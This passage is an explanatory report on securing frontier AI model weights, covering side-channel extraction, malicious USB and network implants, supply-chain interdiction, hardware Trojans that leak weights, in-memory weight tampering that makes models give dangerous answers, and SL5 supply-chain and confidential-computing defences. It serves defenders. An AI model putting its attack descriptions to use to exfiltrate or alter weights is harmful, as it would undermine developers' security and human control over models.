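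Side channels can also expose what users type. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports recovering prompts and answers from emissions picked up close to a Raspberry Pi 5, an inexpensive single-board computer, running a small language model with about a billion weights.

Recovering the weights themselves takes much more effort. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) extracted them from networks running on Nvidia Jetson devices, small computers for products such as robots. The attack required physical access to the device, knowledge of the model's architecture, control over its inputs, and about 15 million measurements over ten days, according to the survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026). *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes an attack that recovers a single weight from power measurements.

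The most relevant experiment for large models is *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers. It targeted Tensor Cores, the specialized circuits that do most of the AI arithmetic in recent Nvidia GPUs. With a probe at the exposed chip of a newer Jetson, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, whereas the *FlashNext-RL* file holds more than 110 billion weights. Each recovered weight took an average of 100,000 to 300,000 measurements, compared with millions in the earlier work, and they still had to choose the inputs.

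The team also tested the attack on a consumer graphics card, the RTX 4090, while it ran a language model with about a billion weights. They took 2 million measurements with an antenna a meter away, behind glass. They then tried to identify one weight in each of three parts of the model, assuming they already knew the seven weights before it. That left 5,106 possible values for each weight. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. Horvath and colleagues conclude that weights do leak at this distance but that exploiting the leak is "not yet practical".

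None of these experiments used a data-center accelerator. Such a chip does far more calculations at once, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one weight. It also sits under cooling equipment in a metal case, surrounded by other chips doing similar work. Horvath and colleagues warn that even on a consumer card, removing the heat sink to get a probe close could make the GPU overheat and shut down. A frontier model is also spread over many accelerators, so an observer would have to measure many of them. These obstacles make full extraction look very unlikely with published methods, though they don't rule out leaks of smaller secrets.

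IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is "likely poorly defended" against side channels. Its report, which draws on 21 experts, says that outside researchers have difficulty checking this because manufacturers keep their designs secret. RAND's experts were sharply divided. The difference is partly due to what the attacker wants to steal. IAPS gives encryption keys as its example, while the strongest doubts in RAND's report are about stealing the full weights. A chip can be poorly defended and still never leak enough data to reconstruct a frontier model.

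Neither report settles how easily someone could extract a key from a data-center accelerator. The accelerator experiments described above recovered architectures, prompts and weights, but no keys. But researchers have repeatedly extracted keys from other kinds of computers, and RAND considers AI accelerators more vulnerable because they are relatively new. It makes sense to protect keys as if these chips leak, and to fund independent tests of data-center accelerators, since experiments on Jetsons and gaming cards can't show how easily keys could be extracted from them.

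### Which defenses stop which leaks

Distance is the simplest defense because all of these signals weaken as they spread. It works best against heat and magnetism, which the experiments in the table detected from a meter away at most. Keeping unapproved equipment a few meters from any machine that handles keys would have defeated those attacks. This restriction should cover phones and smartwatches, which contain microphones and radios. RAND includes a ban on unauthorized devices in SL4. Distance is less dependable against radio, as TrojPix and ModelSpy show, and the attacker may be in a neighboring room that the developer doesn't control.

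Solid walls, covered windows and covers over indicator lights easily block light. Sound is harder to block, because removing loudspeakers eliminates only some channels. Guri's experiments with fans and screens show that a computer can also send data by sound without a loudspeaker. Soundproofing and a ban on devices with microphones protect against both kinds of sound channel, and against someone listening to passwords being typed.

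Metal shielding is the main defense against radio leaks. *ODINI* says it makes most covert channels ineffective, and Horvath and colleagues say it would stop the leakage they measured from a meter away. It would not have stopped their closer attack, in which they had the device in hand. *ODINI* and MagWhisper demonstrated that low-frequency magnetic fields pass through an ordinary Faraday cage, so a shielded room still needs a zone around it where nobody can leave a receiver.

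Extra shielding may not stop a video cable from leaking data. When Zhang and colleagues wrapped more shielding around a cable that already had some, their receiver still read more than 91 percent of the bits correctly. They consider it more effective to replace the cable with a link that doesn't leak, such as optical fiber. For a server, leaving out the monitor is simpler.

Wires that pass through the shielding need separate treatment, because a power line can carry a signal out of a shielded room. PowerHammer sent data over power lines at 1,000 bits per second. Power conditioning reduces this risk by filtering out rapid variations in the current. The filters have to be where the line enters the protected area. If they were farther out, a receiver could read the signal before it reached them.

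Noise helps when a defender can't contain a signal. Equipment can transmit interference over the frequencies that carry the leaked signal, and a chip can do its calculations in a random order or mix random numbers into them. RAND's measures for SL5 include adding noise and time delays, and making a model take the same time to respond whatever the input. Noise usually slows an attacker without stopping them. Horvath and colleagues, for example, averaged 500 measurements for each input to bring out a faint signal. Changing keys regularly makes the delay more useful, because the attacker has less time to measure any one key.

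The most direct way to protect a key is to keep it inside a hardware security module, a device that uses keys internally and never releases them. Malicious code can use the module to decrypt data but can't read the key, so it can't leak the key through a covert channel. It might still read the decrypted weights, but then it would again have to send an enormous file. RAND recommends developing similar devices for AI, with an interface that permits only the operations a model needs.

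Security modules can have side channels too, and RAND notes that capable attackers use power and timing measurements against such hardware. But a developer needs far fewer of these modules than accelerators, so it can afford a shielded room with filtered power for them and can keep other equipment well away.

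## Malicious cables, drives and hidden computers

The USB drives that carried malware across air gaps were mostly ordinary drives with malicious files on them. Attackers can also use hardware that is itself malicious, such as a device that looks like a USB drive but acts as a keyboard, a charging cable with a chip inside, or a pocket-sized computer left behind a cabinet. Scanning the files on such a device may find nothing, because the harmful program can be stored in its electronics.

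These devices work because computers readily accept new hardware. When someone plugs in a USB device, it sends the computer a short description of itself, and the computer normally doesn't check whether the description is true. Keyboards get especially wide access. They have to work before anyone logs in so that people can type their passwords, and after that the computer treats every keystroke as coming from the person who logged in. Many office networks are just as open, because their switches, the boxes that join machines into a network, pass traffic for whatever someone connects.

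Malicious USB drives and cables are cheap. In 2024, RAND priced a USB drive that injects keystrokes at $80 and a USB cable with a hidden chip for remote control at $180. Both fit within the $1,000 limit RAND sets for amateurs, its weakest class of attacker. RAND notes that the drive would let an attacker run code but not necessarily get any data out.

Getting a malicious device into the right socket is harder than buying one. Someone who plugs it in personally runs a higher risk of arrest than a hacker abroad. But an attacker can instead leave the device where an employee will find it. RAND says that people very commonly plug in drives they have found to see what is on them, and that very few are careful about which cable they use.

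### The Sumitomo Mitsui case

In 2004, a gang tried to steal £229 million from the London office of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui. According to RAND, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keyloggers, which record what people type. That account dates from early 2005, when Accountancy Age's *Bank attack used key-loggers costing just £20* cited unnamed sources who said that cleaners, or people posing as cleaners, had attached recording devices to the bank's PCs. Officials later denied that account, according to iTnews' *How to clean up after Sumitomo Mitsui*.

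The Register's *How police busted UK's biggest cybercrime case* (2009), which draws on an interview with the lead police investigator, Marc Kirby, reports instead that the gang used commercial keylogging software and no special hardware. A security supervisor, Kevin O'Donoghue, let two hackers into the building. When other workers asked about them, he said they were there for a card game. SecurityInfoWatch reports that he made three secret visits with them in September 2004, using other employees' security cards. Graham Cluley's *Jail for gang who attempted £229m bank robbery* says the hackers installed the software from USB sticks.

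The software stayed in place for three or four weeks, according to iTnews' *Foiling a thoroughly modern bank heist*. The bank's antivirus program missed it. The firewall had nothing to detect, because the software saved its recordings on the PC and the hackers came back in person to collect them. The recordings contained usernames and passwords for Swift, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. The hackers spent part of a weekend trying to send the money abroad, but they made an error in the transfer details, and the bank lost nothing.

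Staff discovered the break-in when they returned and found network cables cut and computers not working. O'Donoghue had turned down the sensitivity of the motion-triggered cameras but missed two or three, which recorded him with the two men. The keylogger had also recorded much of the hackers' own activity. All three pleaded guilty.

The correction affects which defenses matter, because a search for strange hardware on the backs of PCs would have found nothing, and the man who let the hackers in was responsible for security. The bank later introduced one-time passwords and fingerprint checks, and linked its door system to its computer logins. A recorded one-time password is useless once its owner has used it, and the link to the door system can expose someone who logs in at a desk without having entered the building. RAND similarly asks that, from SL2 upward, anyone with direct access to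 the weights use a physical security key to log in. These measures limit the value of a stolen password, but malicious code on an infected computer can still act while the real user is logged in.

### Drives sent by mail

The criminal group FIN7 mailed malicious USB devices to its victims, so it didn't need an insider. The FBI first warned about this in March 2020, after the security firm Trustwave found one that had reached a US hospitality company. Weigand reports in *FIN7 cybercrime group sending USB devices to US companies* that the device came with a $50 gift card and a fake letter from the retailer Best Buy.

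The FBI issued a second warning in January 2022. Since August 2021, companies in transportation, insurance and defense had reported similar packages sent by post and courier. Some appeared to come from the US health department and contained letters about COVID-19 guidelines. Others looked like gifts from Amazon, with a forged thank-you note. HC3 (2022), a health-sector security bulletin that summarizes the warning, gives November 2021 as the start date for the packages sent to defense firms.

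The devices looked like USB drives but registered as keyboards and typed commands that downloaded malware. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes the FBI as saying that in the cases the bureau investigated, the group gained administrator access, spread to other machines and installed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Neither report specifies how many recipients plugged in a device or how long the group stayed in their networks.

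Blocking USB storage, a common office policy, would not have stopped these devices, because they registered as keyboards. Guards at the entrance would not have stopped them either, since the devices came by mail. But packages like these go to people at desks, who have no reason to carry a free gift into a server room.

### A hidden computer at an Indonesian bank

In 2024, the security team at a bank in Indonesia found a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, connected to a network switch behind a cash machine. The computer's 4G modem let intruders enter the bank's internal network over a mobile connection, without passing through the bank's firewall. The security company Group-IB investigated and published the case in 2025.

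Group-IB's *UNC2891* (2025) attributes the device to UNC2891, a criminal group that specializes in banks, but does not identify the person who connected it. The device first tried to reach another machine on February 4, 2024, and was still in use on June 6, so it went unnoticed for at least four months. In 2022, Group-IB had investigated an earlier attack by the group on the same bank and found more than 30 compromised systems and traces going back to November 2017. The group may have used the Raspberry Pi to get back in after that clean-up, though Group-IB doesn't say so.

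The intruders moved from the cash machine's switch to a monitoring server that was connected to almost every server in the bank's data center. They also took over a mail server with its own internet connection, and Group-IB found that they used it to keep their access after staff removed the Raspberry Pi. Investigators noticed that the monitoring server was still trying to contact the missing device. The usual tools for listing running programs did not show why, and investigators found the hidden programs only in a copy of the server's memory. The group wanted to reach the system that handles cash-machine transactions and make fraudulent withdrawals, but the bank and Group-IB stopped them before they reached it.

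Of the published incidents, this one applies most directly to a training cluster. The intruders started from a socket in an exposed place and got into a data center through a machine that had to connect to everything. Clusters have monitoring and management systems with similarly broad connections. A developer can limit the damage by letting a monitoring system receive reports from servers but not log in to them.

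The modem could also be used to send out model weights. At 10 million bits per second, a plausible upload speed for 4G, sending the 225-gigabyte *FlashNext-RL* file would take about two days, and sending a terabyte would take about nine. A limit on the company's main internet connection would not affect that traffic, so an outbound rate cap (a hardware-enforced limit on how much data can leave a protected system per second) has to apply to the system that holds the weights.

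A simpler device turned up in December 2026. *Inside A Trojan Power Strip* (List, 2026) describes a power strip that a client of the security firm OffSeq had grown suspicious of. Someone had hidden a network-connected camera made from mass-market parts inside it. The camera had recorded months of conversation but no useful video. A bug like this threatens research ideas much more than weights.

None of these incidents is known to involve an AI developer, and there appears to be no public case from 2025 or 2026 of a device planted at a data center or AI company. The banks are a reasonable comparison for a company with valuable systems and a professional security team. Their cases show that such devices can go unnoticed for months, but provide little evidence of how often anyone tries this against AI companies.

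### Office laptops and locked racks

An office laptop is easy to reach because its owner plugs in chargers, screens and headsets all day and takes it home and on trips. A malicious device connected to it gives an attacker roughly the employee's own access to email, documents and passwords, and a starting point for reaching other systems. The attacker gets the weights only if the laptop holds a copy or the employee's account can read one. RAND's SL2 allows weights only on servers, and SL3 requires even authorized staff to use a copy-resistant interface.

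A server in a locked rack is much harder to reach, and a fake keyboard is less useful there because usually nobody is logged in at the machine itself, so the keystrokes would go to a password prompt. But the server may have the weights in its memory, and a device on the cluster's internal network starts out inside most of the defenses. Anyone who can plug something into a rack has already got past the guards and locks and could do other damage while there, but a hidden device can keep working for months after they leave.

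RAND's prices are therefore a better guide to the difficulty of attacking laptops than of attacking servers. An amateur can afford the cable and can probably get it to an employee. Getting it into a guarded data hall takes an insider, a convincing pretext or a break-in, and the price of a device, such as $80 for a drive, doesn't include any of these.

### Controls on ports and devices

Disabling ports, like banning USB drives, works best on servers. A physical block or a change to the hardware is more dependable than a software setting, which an intruder with administrator rights can reverse. RAND's SL5 includes disabling most communication at the hardware level. Network ports need the same treatment as USB ports, and Group-IB recommends physically securing switch ports. A laptop's charging port often carries data too, so a company can't disable every port, but it can give staff its own chargers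 and cables so they have less reason to borrow them.

Allowing only approved devices suits laptops better. RAND considers configuring computers to refuse or report unapproved devices more reliable than telling people not to plug them in. The rule has to cover keyboards as well as storage, or it would miss FIN7's drives. A USB device supplies its own description, so one made for a particular target could copy the description of an approved device. An approved list therefore protects well against mailed and found devices, but less well against a state.

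Networks have a stronger version of this control. At SL3, RAND asks for 802.1X, a standard that makes a device prove its identity before a switch will carry its traffic. The device can do this with a secret key, which is much harder to copy than a description. The Indonesian bank's network automatically gave the Raspberry Pi three addresses, but it would probably have given it none if that switch had properly enforced 802.1X. The control does not help if the attacker takes over an approved machine, and companies often have to exempt older equipment that doesn't support it.

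Searches at the door are worth the trouble at a data hall, which few people enter and where almost nobody needs to bring electronics. The operator can make them simpler by keeping tools, cables and spare parts inside, so that any device in a visitor's bag is out of place. In an office full of phones and chargers, a guard can't tell a malicious cable from a normal one. Searches also depend on the guards, as O'Donoghue's role at Sumitomo Mitsui shows, so someone outside the guard team should check their work. (How to vet and escort people who have permission to enter is a separate problem.)

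Regular inspections limit how long a hidden device can stay in place. RAND's SL3 includes routine, meticulous sweeps for unauthorized devices, and SL5 adds rigorous inspections of the equipment itself. Monthly checks behind the cash machine might have cut the Raspberry Pi's stay from months to weeks. An extra box on a switch is much easier to spot than a cable swapped for an identical-looking one. Consumer hidden-camera detectors do badly in tests. Comparing each rack with a photograph and parts list from the last inspection is slower but more dependable.

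Alerts can flag new hardware within minutes, but someone has to act on them. RAND expects a company to be able to see and track every device on its network from SL2, which makes this one of the cheaper controls. *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Claroty found consoles, streaming sticks and cars on hospital and industrial networks. Where staff constantly connect such devices, an unfamiliar one attracts little attention. A training cluster has a known list of equipment, so an unlisted device there is a much clearer warning. Repairs change the list often, but the operator can match each alert to a repair order and investigate any that has none. Alerts will still miss a device that only listens and never identifies itself to the computer or the network.

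For a cluster, disabled ports, 802.1X and alerts should come first, because they work continuously and don't rely on a guard recognizing a disguised object. Searches and inspections are meant to catch the devices that get past these controls. When staff find a device, they should record what it was connected to before unplugging it. They should then examine every machine it contacted, including its memory, because removing the device may not remove the intruders. At the Indonesian bank, they still had access to the mail server after the Raspberry Pi was gone.

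## Hardware altered before delivery

Port locks, device lists and rack inspections guard against equipment that doesn't belong. They help much less when an expected server arrives on time with the right serial number but was altered in transit. A hardware implant is a secretly added component or modification, and interdiction is intercepting equipment in transit to alter it. An attacker with enough influence over a factory can make the change earlier, during board assembly or chip manufacturing.

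### Shipments the NSA intercepted

The best public evidence of interdiction comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA) itself. In June 2010, a manager described the practice in an internal article, *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*, which journalists published in 2014. According to the article, staff intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to targets around the world, took them to a secret location, installed "beacon implants", repacked them and sent them on. The manager ranked these operations among the most productive of Tailored Access Operations, the agency's hacking unit, because they gave it a foothold in networks that were otherwise hard to enter.

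One beacon contacted the NSA after several months, and the agency used it to explore the network. *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a fuller text that identifies the victim as the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, which wanted the equipment for its internet backbone. The NSA hadn't known that the company's mobile network used the same backbone, so the implant gave it more access than it had hoped for.

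The article omits most of what defenders would want to know. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* reports that the company reviewed the document and found no specific products, implant techniques or new vulnerabilities, so it had nothing specific to fix. The article also doesn't make clear whether a beacon was an extra part or a change to the equipment's firmware (its built-in software), which an inspector looking for extra parts would miss. The magazine Der Spiegel, which had published other NSA documents in December 2013, reported that the agency used both methods.

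Der Spiegel also published a catalog of the NSA's tools, including altered monitor cables and USB plugs. WILL's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data*, a public radio summary, notes that many of the entries dated from 2008 and that the magazine thought it had seen only part of the catalog. Der Spiegel found no sign that the manufacturers had cooperated, and the manufacturers told the magazine they did not alter equipment for governments.

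Interdiction was probably a small part of the NSA's hacking. Der Spiegel, quoted by MacDailyNews (2013), reported that the agency expected to have infiltrated about 85,000 computers worldwide by the end of 2013, by far most of them over the internet. The published documents don't show how many shipments the NSA altered, what each operation cost or how often a buyer noticed.

The method required the power to divert a shipment discreetly, a workshop, skilled technicians and help from other intelligence agencies, which suggests OC4 or OC5 in RAND's terms. The Syrian case applies fairly well to a training cluster, which uses the same general kinds of equipment, but unlike a backbone router, a cluster doesn't have to be connected to the outside world. Isolating the cluster's network prevents a beacon from sending signals to its operator, even if the buyer never finds the implant and doesn't know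 whether it is hardware or firmware.

Cisco objected publicly, arguing in *internet security necessary for global technology economy* that governments should not interfere with lawful deliveries of internet equipment. It also began sending boxes for its most sensitive customers to addresses unconnected to them. The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015) reports that Cisco's security chief, John Stewart, hoped this would make it hard to tell whose equipment was in a box. This works only against someone who picks shipments by customer. An AI developer could use the method for spare parts and network equipment, but could hardly disguise the delivery of thousands of accelerators to a large new building.

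### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018, the Bloomberg Businessweek article "The Big Hack" alleged that Chinese military operatives had placed tiny spy chips on server motherboards at factories in China, where subcontractors made the boards for Supermicro, a California company. According to Bloomberg, almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon. Both had reportedly found the chips in 2015, Amazon while examining a video company it planned to buy. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed people as confirming that someone had manipulated the hardware.

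Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story, Apple and Amazon in unusual detail. Apple told Congress that it had investigated and found nothing, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, called on Bloomberg to retract the article. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies' statements, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the same of Apple's and Amazon's assessments. In December 2018, Supermicro announced that an outside firm had tested a sample of its motherboards and found no malicious hardware. The sample included the type pictured in the article and boards that the named companies had bought.

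Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a follow-up, "The Long Hack", in February 2021. It reported that in 2010 the Pentagon had found thousands of its servers sending data about military networks to China, because of code hidden in the chips that start up the machines. It also reported that the FBI had warned some companies about added chips on Supermicro boards. A few sources now spoke by name, but they described briefings from officials and had not examined a board themselves. Supermicro called the article inaccurate and said no US agency had ever contacted it about the alleged investigations.

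More than eight years after the first article, nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. This counts heavily against the 2018 account, since an attack on almost 30 companies should have left many altered boards for researchers to find. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security specialist quoted in the first article, later said he was uncomfortable with how closely its technical details matched hypothetical examples he had given the reporters. However, testing sample boards can't rule out a few altered ones, and officials might have reasons to keep a real case secret. Disproving the claim about added chips also would not disprove the separate 2021 claim about firmware.

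The NSA documents establish that a state can alter equipment before delivery, which justifies precautions without the Supermicro case. A developer shouldn't treat that case as evidence that Chinese agents have put implants on server boards. Factory tampering of the kind Bloomberg described would put altered boards in front of many customers, any of whom might notice, whereas interdiction changes a few devices bound for a chosen victim.

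### Location trackers in AI servers

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips to catch people diverting them to China in breach of export rules. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that the authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation. Five people in the supply chain also said they knew of trackers in shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. All seven sources were anonymous, and Dell said it knew of no such program.

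Most of the trackers were in the packaging. One of the sources said a 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities used trackers.

This is the only one of the three cases that involves AI servers, and it shows that someone can open such a shipment and add electronics without stopping the delivery. But a tracker only has to report its location, which it can do without connecting to the server's circuits or reading any data. An implant that helped steal weights would have to do much more and keep working after the buyer tested the machine. New servers contain no weights, so stealing a shipment is a separate problem from tampering with it.

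Some resellers found trackers and removed them, according to Reuters' sources. Smugglers had a strong reason to look, and the larger trackers were about the size of a smartphone. An ordinary buyer who never opens the case would probably miss even one that large. A developer can look for such devices by having its own staff open and check a share of new servers before installation.

### Malicious circuits inside a chip

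A board inspection can't find changes inside a chip, such as a hardware Trojan (a malicious circuit hidden in the chip's design). *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, October 2025) showed that a hardware Trojan could leak the weights of small models from a wireless device by hiding them in the device's normal Wi-Fi traffic. A second device within range could then collect them.

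The largest model tested was 22 megabytes and took just under two hours to leak. The smallest, which reads handwritten digits, took 20 seconds. With a strong signal, the leaked copies worked as well as the originals, but with a weaker one, the receiver needed up to nine copies of each model to correct the errors. Leaking nine copies of the largest model would take almost 18 hours.

The attacker must design or manufacture the chip, or persuade a company that does to help, and must also know the model's architecture. The team's test boards had no room for an AI accelerator, so they supplied the weights from outside. The experiment therefore shows that the wireless channel works, but not that a Trojan can read weights from a working accelerator without disturbing it.

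The attack is poorly suited to stealing weights from a training cluster. At the rate the team calculated, about 25,000 bits per second, the 225-gigabyte *FlashNext-RL* file would take more than two years to leak, and a terabyte would take about ten. One chip also holds only part of a frontier model. Servers in a cluster don't need Wi-Fi, so a buyer can have the radios removed. Keys are again the exception, because a 256-bit key would leak in about a hundredth of a second. Barbaza and colleagues note that earlier researchers generally used such channels to steal keys.

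The findings on detection apply more widely than the attack itself. The Trojan added about 1 percent to the logic in the device's radio section and had no noticeable effect on power use. Taking a chip apart layer by layer and photographing it is slow and expensive, destroys the chip, and could still miss a change this small. Test programs that search for hidden circuits need the chip's design files, which a buyer doesn't have. A buyer could compare a chip's power use and emissions with those of a chip known to be clean, but no clean chip exists if the factory altered all of them.

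Researchers have trained a neural network to recognize several known kinds of hidden signal in radio traffic, including the kind used here. Barbaza and colleagues expect the network to be unreliable against new kinds.

### Tampering with a model in memory

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published research with Nvidia on how compromised components in an AI server can affect the model it runs. Developers commonly check that a weight file is genuine before they load it. According to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), Eclypsium found that a component with enough privileges can change the weights in memory after the check, so the model that answers users differs from the one that was checked.

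*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, by the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), describes two demonstrations. In one, researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said that such attacks take less than a minute and that users would not notice them. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, and the company briefed the NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

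*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports Eclypsium's list of what controls a running model, including software, firmware, memory controllers and management processors. The host computer is the easiest target. A subtle change could make a coding model choose unsafe components or write a particular kind of insecure code, and testers might miss it because the rest of the model's work would look normal. Eclypsium's own announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), stresses that traditional security tools do not detect the tampering.

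*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers flipped a single bit in GPU memory and cut a model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. Any user would notice such a drop. Eclypsium's demonstrations are more worrying for a developer because the altered models still gave plausible answers.

The demonstrations described in CNN's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) worked remotely, and nobody has tied them to altered equipment in a real delivery. Eclypsium, whose research the article covers, did not find spy chips in AI servers, though the headline could suggest that it had. The research is relevant to the supply chain because developers buy many of these components from other companies, and a component that arrived already compromised might give an attacker the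 access that Eclypsium describes.

The findings are more directly about sabotage than theft, and the reports don't describe any theft of weights. A component that can change weights in memory may well be able to read them, but it would still have to get a very large file out of the building.

Nvidia told reporters that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong controls on memory access block these routes. That is compatible with Eclypsium's findings, since those controls help only where the operator has turned them on and the firmware behind them is sound. Eclypsium used Nvidia's platform but said that other companies' equipment had the same problem. Eclypsium sells products for checking hardware and firmware, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

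### Why altered parts are hard to find

A large cluster contains too many parts for anyone to examine each one closely, and many of them have small controllers with their own firmware. Repairs keep adding new parts after the first inspection.

Nvidia warns that servers' remote-maintenance controllers often run firmware from other companies and operate outside the usual security monitoring. An attacker who compromises one can keep access to the systems it controls, in ways that may be impossible to detect. Nvidia says it rigorously tests the controllers in its own servers, including those from outside vendors, but buyers mostly have to rely on that assurance.

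A buyer also has little to compare a suspect part with. Manufacturers treat their designs as trade secrets, and there are so few suppliers that a developer can't easily insist on seeing the designs. Legitimate changes between production batches can make two untampered boards look different.

Osborne reports that counterfeit chips are slipping into global distribution channels. Most counterfeiters presumably want money, not secrets, but if a buyer's checks on where its parts come from fail to catch a fake, they are also too weak to stop a spy from supplying an altered part.

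### The SL5 draft's supply-chain rules

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes supply-chain rules for developers facing the most capable states. The draft is preliminary, and for most of these rules it refers to existing NIST guidance. It covers accelerators in more detail because office security standards were not written for them.

#### Supplier inventories

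The draft calls for an inventory of all suppliers that records what each one provides and how much damage it could do. It also calls for the main contractors to pass security requirements down to their subcontractors, with checks on the suppliers' own suppliers and the companies that supply those.

An inventory can reveal an unapproved seller or a part with no clear origin, but it can't detect an implant. If the developer also records which machine contains which part, it can respond faster when a supplier turns out to have a problem. An inventory would not have helped against the NSA, which altered genuine equipment after it had left the factory. To address that, a developer needs a record of who held each shipment and when, along with seals that show whether anyone opened it. Seals are less likely to deter an intelligence service that has time to replace them than a careless intruder.

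The draft recommends lists of approved manufacturers and bidders to keep out counterfeits. These lists should work well against a dishonest reseller but don't protect against a spy at an approved company. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest the Trusted Foundry program, through which the US government obtains chips from vetted suppliers. Private companies can use it only if they are contracting for the government.

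#### Sample tests of accelerators

Before accepting a delivery, the developer would test a sample of the accelerators. Each chip should keep the host computer out of its memory, reject firmware that lacks a valid signature, and provide valid attestation, a signed statement of what the chip is and what software it is running.

These tests should catch missing features, faulty chips and many counterfeits, which would lack the keys a genuine chip uses to sign its attestation. They should also expose crude tampering that breaks one of the three protections. But a Trojan that leaves all three working would pass. Malicious firmware with the manufacturer's real signature would also pass, because the chip checks who signed the code, not whether the code is safe.

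Sampling has a limit of its own, whatever the test. The chance that a random sample includes at least one altered unit is roughly:

chance = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Here s is the share of units the developer tests, and k is the number of altered units in the delivery. The table applies this to a delivery of 100,000 accelerators.

| Altered units | Chance with 1,000 tested | Chance with 10,000 tested |
|---|---|---|
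| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | About 10% | About 65% |
| 100 | About 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures assume, optimistically, that the test always recognizes an altered unit. Even with a perfect test, sampling would probably miss altered boxes like those the NSA sent to Syria if there were only a few. Sampling is much better at finding changes that a factory made to a large part of its output. A developer is more likely to catch interdiction if it selects some units because of damaged packaging, an unexplained delay or an unusual route. NIST's guidance similarly treats changes in packaging or factory location as grounds for inspection.

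#### X-ray and electrical inspection

Critical components would also undergo physical inspection before first use and periodically afterward. The draft mentions X-rays, analysis of materials and electrical tests. An X-ray can show an extra chip, a component hidden inside a connector or a part that doesn't match its neighbors. If the boards in Bloomberg's 2018 story existed, this kind of inspection should have found them, as long as the inspector had a reliable image of the correct board to compare against.

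X-rays of a whole board don't show whether someone has changed the code stored in its memory chips, and they aren't detailed enough to check billions of transistors. Electrical tests can detect an unexpected connection or unusual power use, but Barbaza and colleagues' Trojan had no distinctive power signature. Staff need to check firmware separately by comparing the code on the device with a copy obtained directly from the manufacturer. They should read the code without relying on the device's own report, which compromised firmware could falsify.

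Inspection is also slow, and the inspectors need supervision because they could tamper with the new servers they open. It makes sense to concentrate on parts that handle cryptographic keys or control other machines, because there are far fewer of them than accelerators and the developer can examine more of each batch.

To guard against changes inside a chip, the draft relies mainly on the manufacturer. It recommends that chip companies use anti-tamper measures from design through manufacturing and build chips that resist tampering while running. It also recommends that developers screen people who work on critical hardware. Thiergart and colleagues concede that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing could "bypass all other security mechanisms". Developers would have to negotiate these measures years ahead, before the chip's design is final, which a company that buys accelerators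 off the shelf cannot do.

#### Diverse sources

The draft recommends using several suppliers where possible and adding other safeguards where the market doesn't allow it. With two suppliers, a shortage or a bad batch at one doesn't stop all work. Whether this also protects the weights depends on how the developer arranges the equipment.

If a developer runs its model on accelerators from two manufacturers, an attacker needs to compromise only one manufacturer to place altered chips where they handle the weights. The second supplier gives the attacker another company to try, though each set of chips may handle only part of the model. Using two suppliers therefore improves reliability more than it protects the secrecy of the weights.

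Buying from two suppliers works better when data has to pass through both suppliers' products in turn. For connections between buildings, Thiergart and colleagues require at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. If one has a hidden flaw that weakens its encryption, someone tapping the line still has to break the other's encryption. This protects the data even if the developer doesn't know that either device is flawed.

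## Reading memory from a running server: the 2025 attacks on confidential computing

Chipmakers designed confidential computing to protect data while a server is using it, when disk encryption no longer helps. In the fall of 2025, university researchers with physical access to the hardware defeated it on Intel and AMD servers, using equipment that cost between €50 and $1,000.

### How confidential computing works

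Confidential computing runs a program inside a trusted execution environment, which the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The server's operator still controls the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers), but can't use either to read what is inside the environment. A paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, sketches how an AI company could use this to protect its customers' data and its model.

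*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how confidential computing works on a server with Intel processors and recent Nvidia GPUs. The processor sets up a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor and operating system never hold. The GPU also starts in a confidential mode. The hardware then encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs if the server has several.

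Before any secret data moves, the processor and the GPU each produce a signed attestation of their identity and software. The developer checks both from a computer it trusts. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after the checks succeed, and the developer can also withhold the key to the weights until then. The developer can therefore send the weights to the server as an encrypted file that the server's operator has no key to open.

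*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that the weights are still unencrypted in the GPU's own memory. The hardware controls which code may read that memory, but the GPU reads the weights constantly, and encrypting them would slow it down too much.

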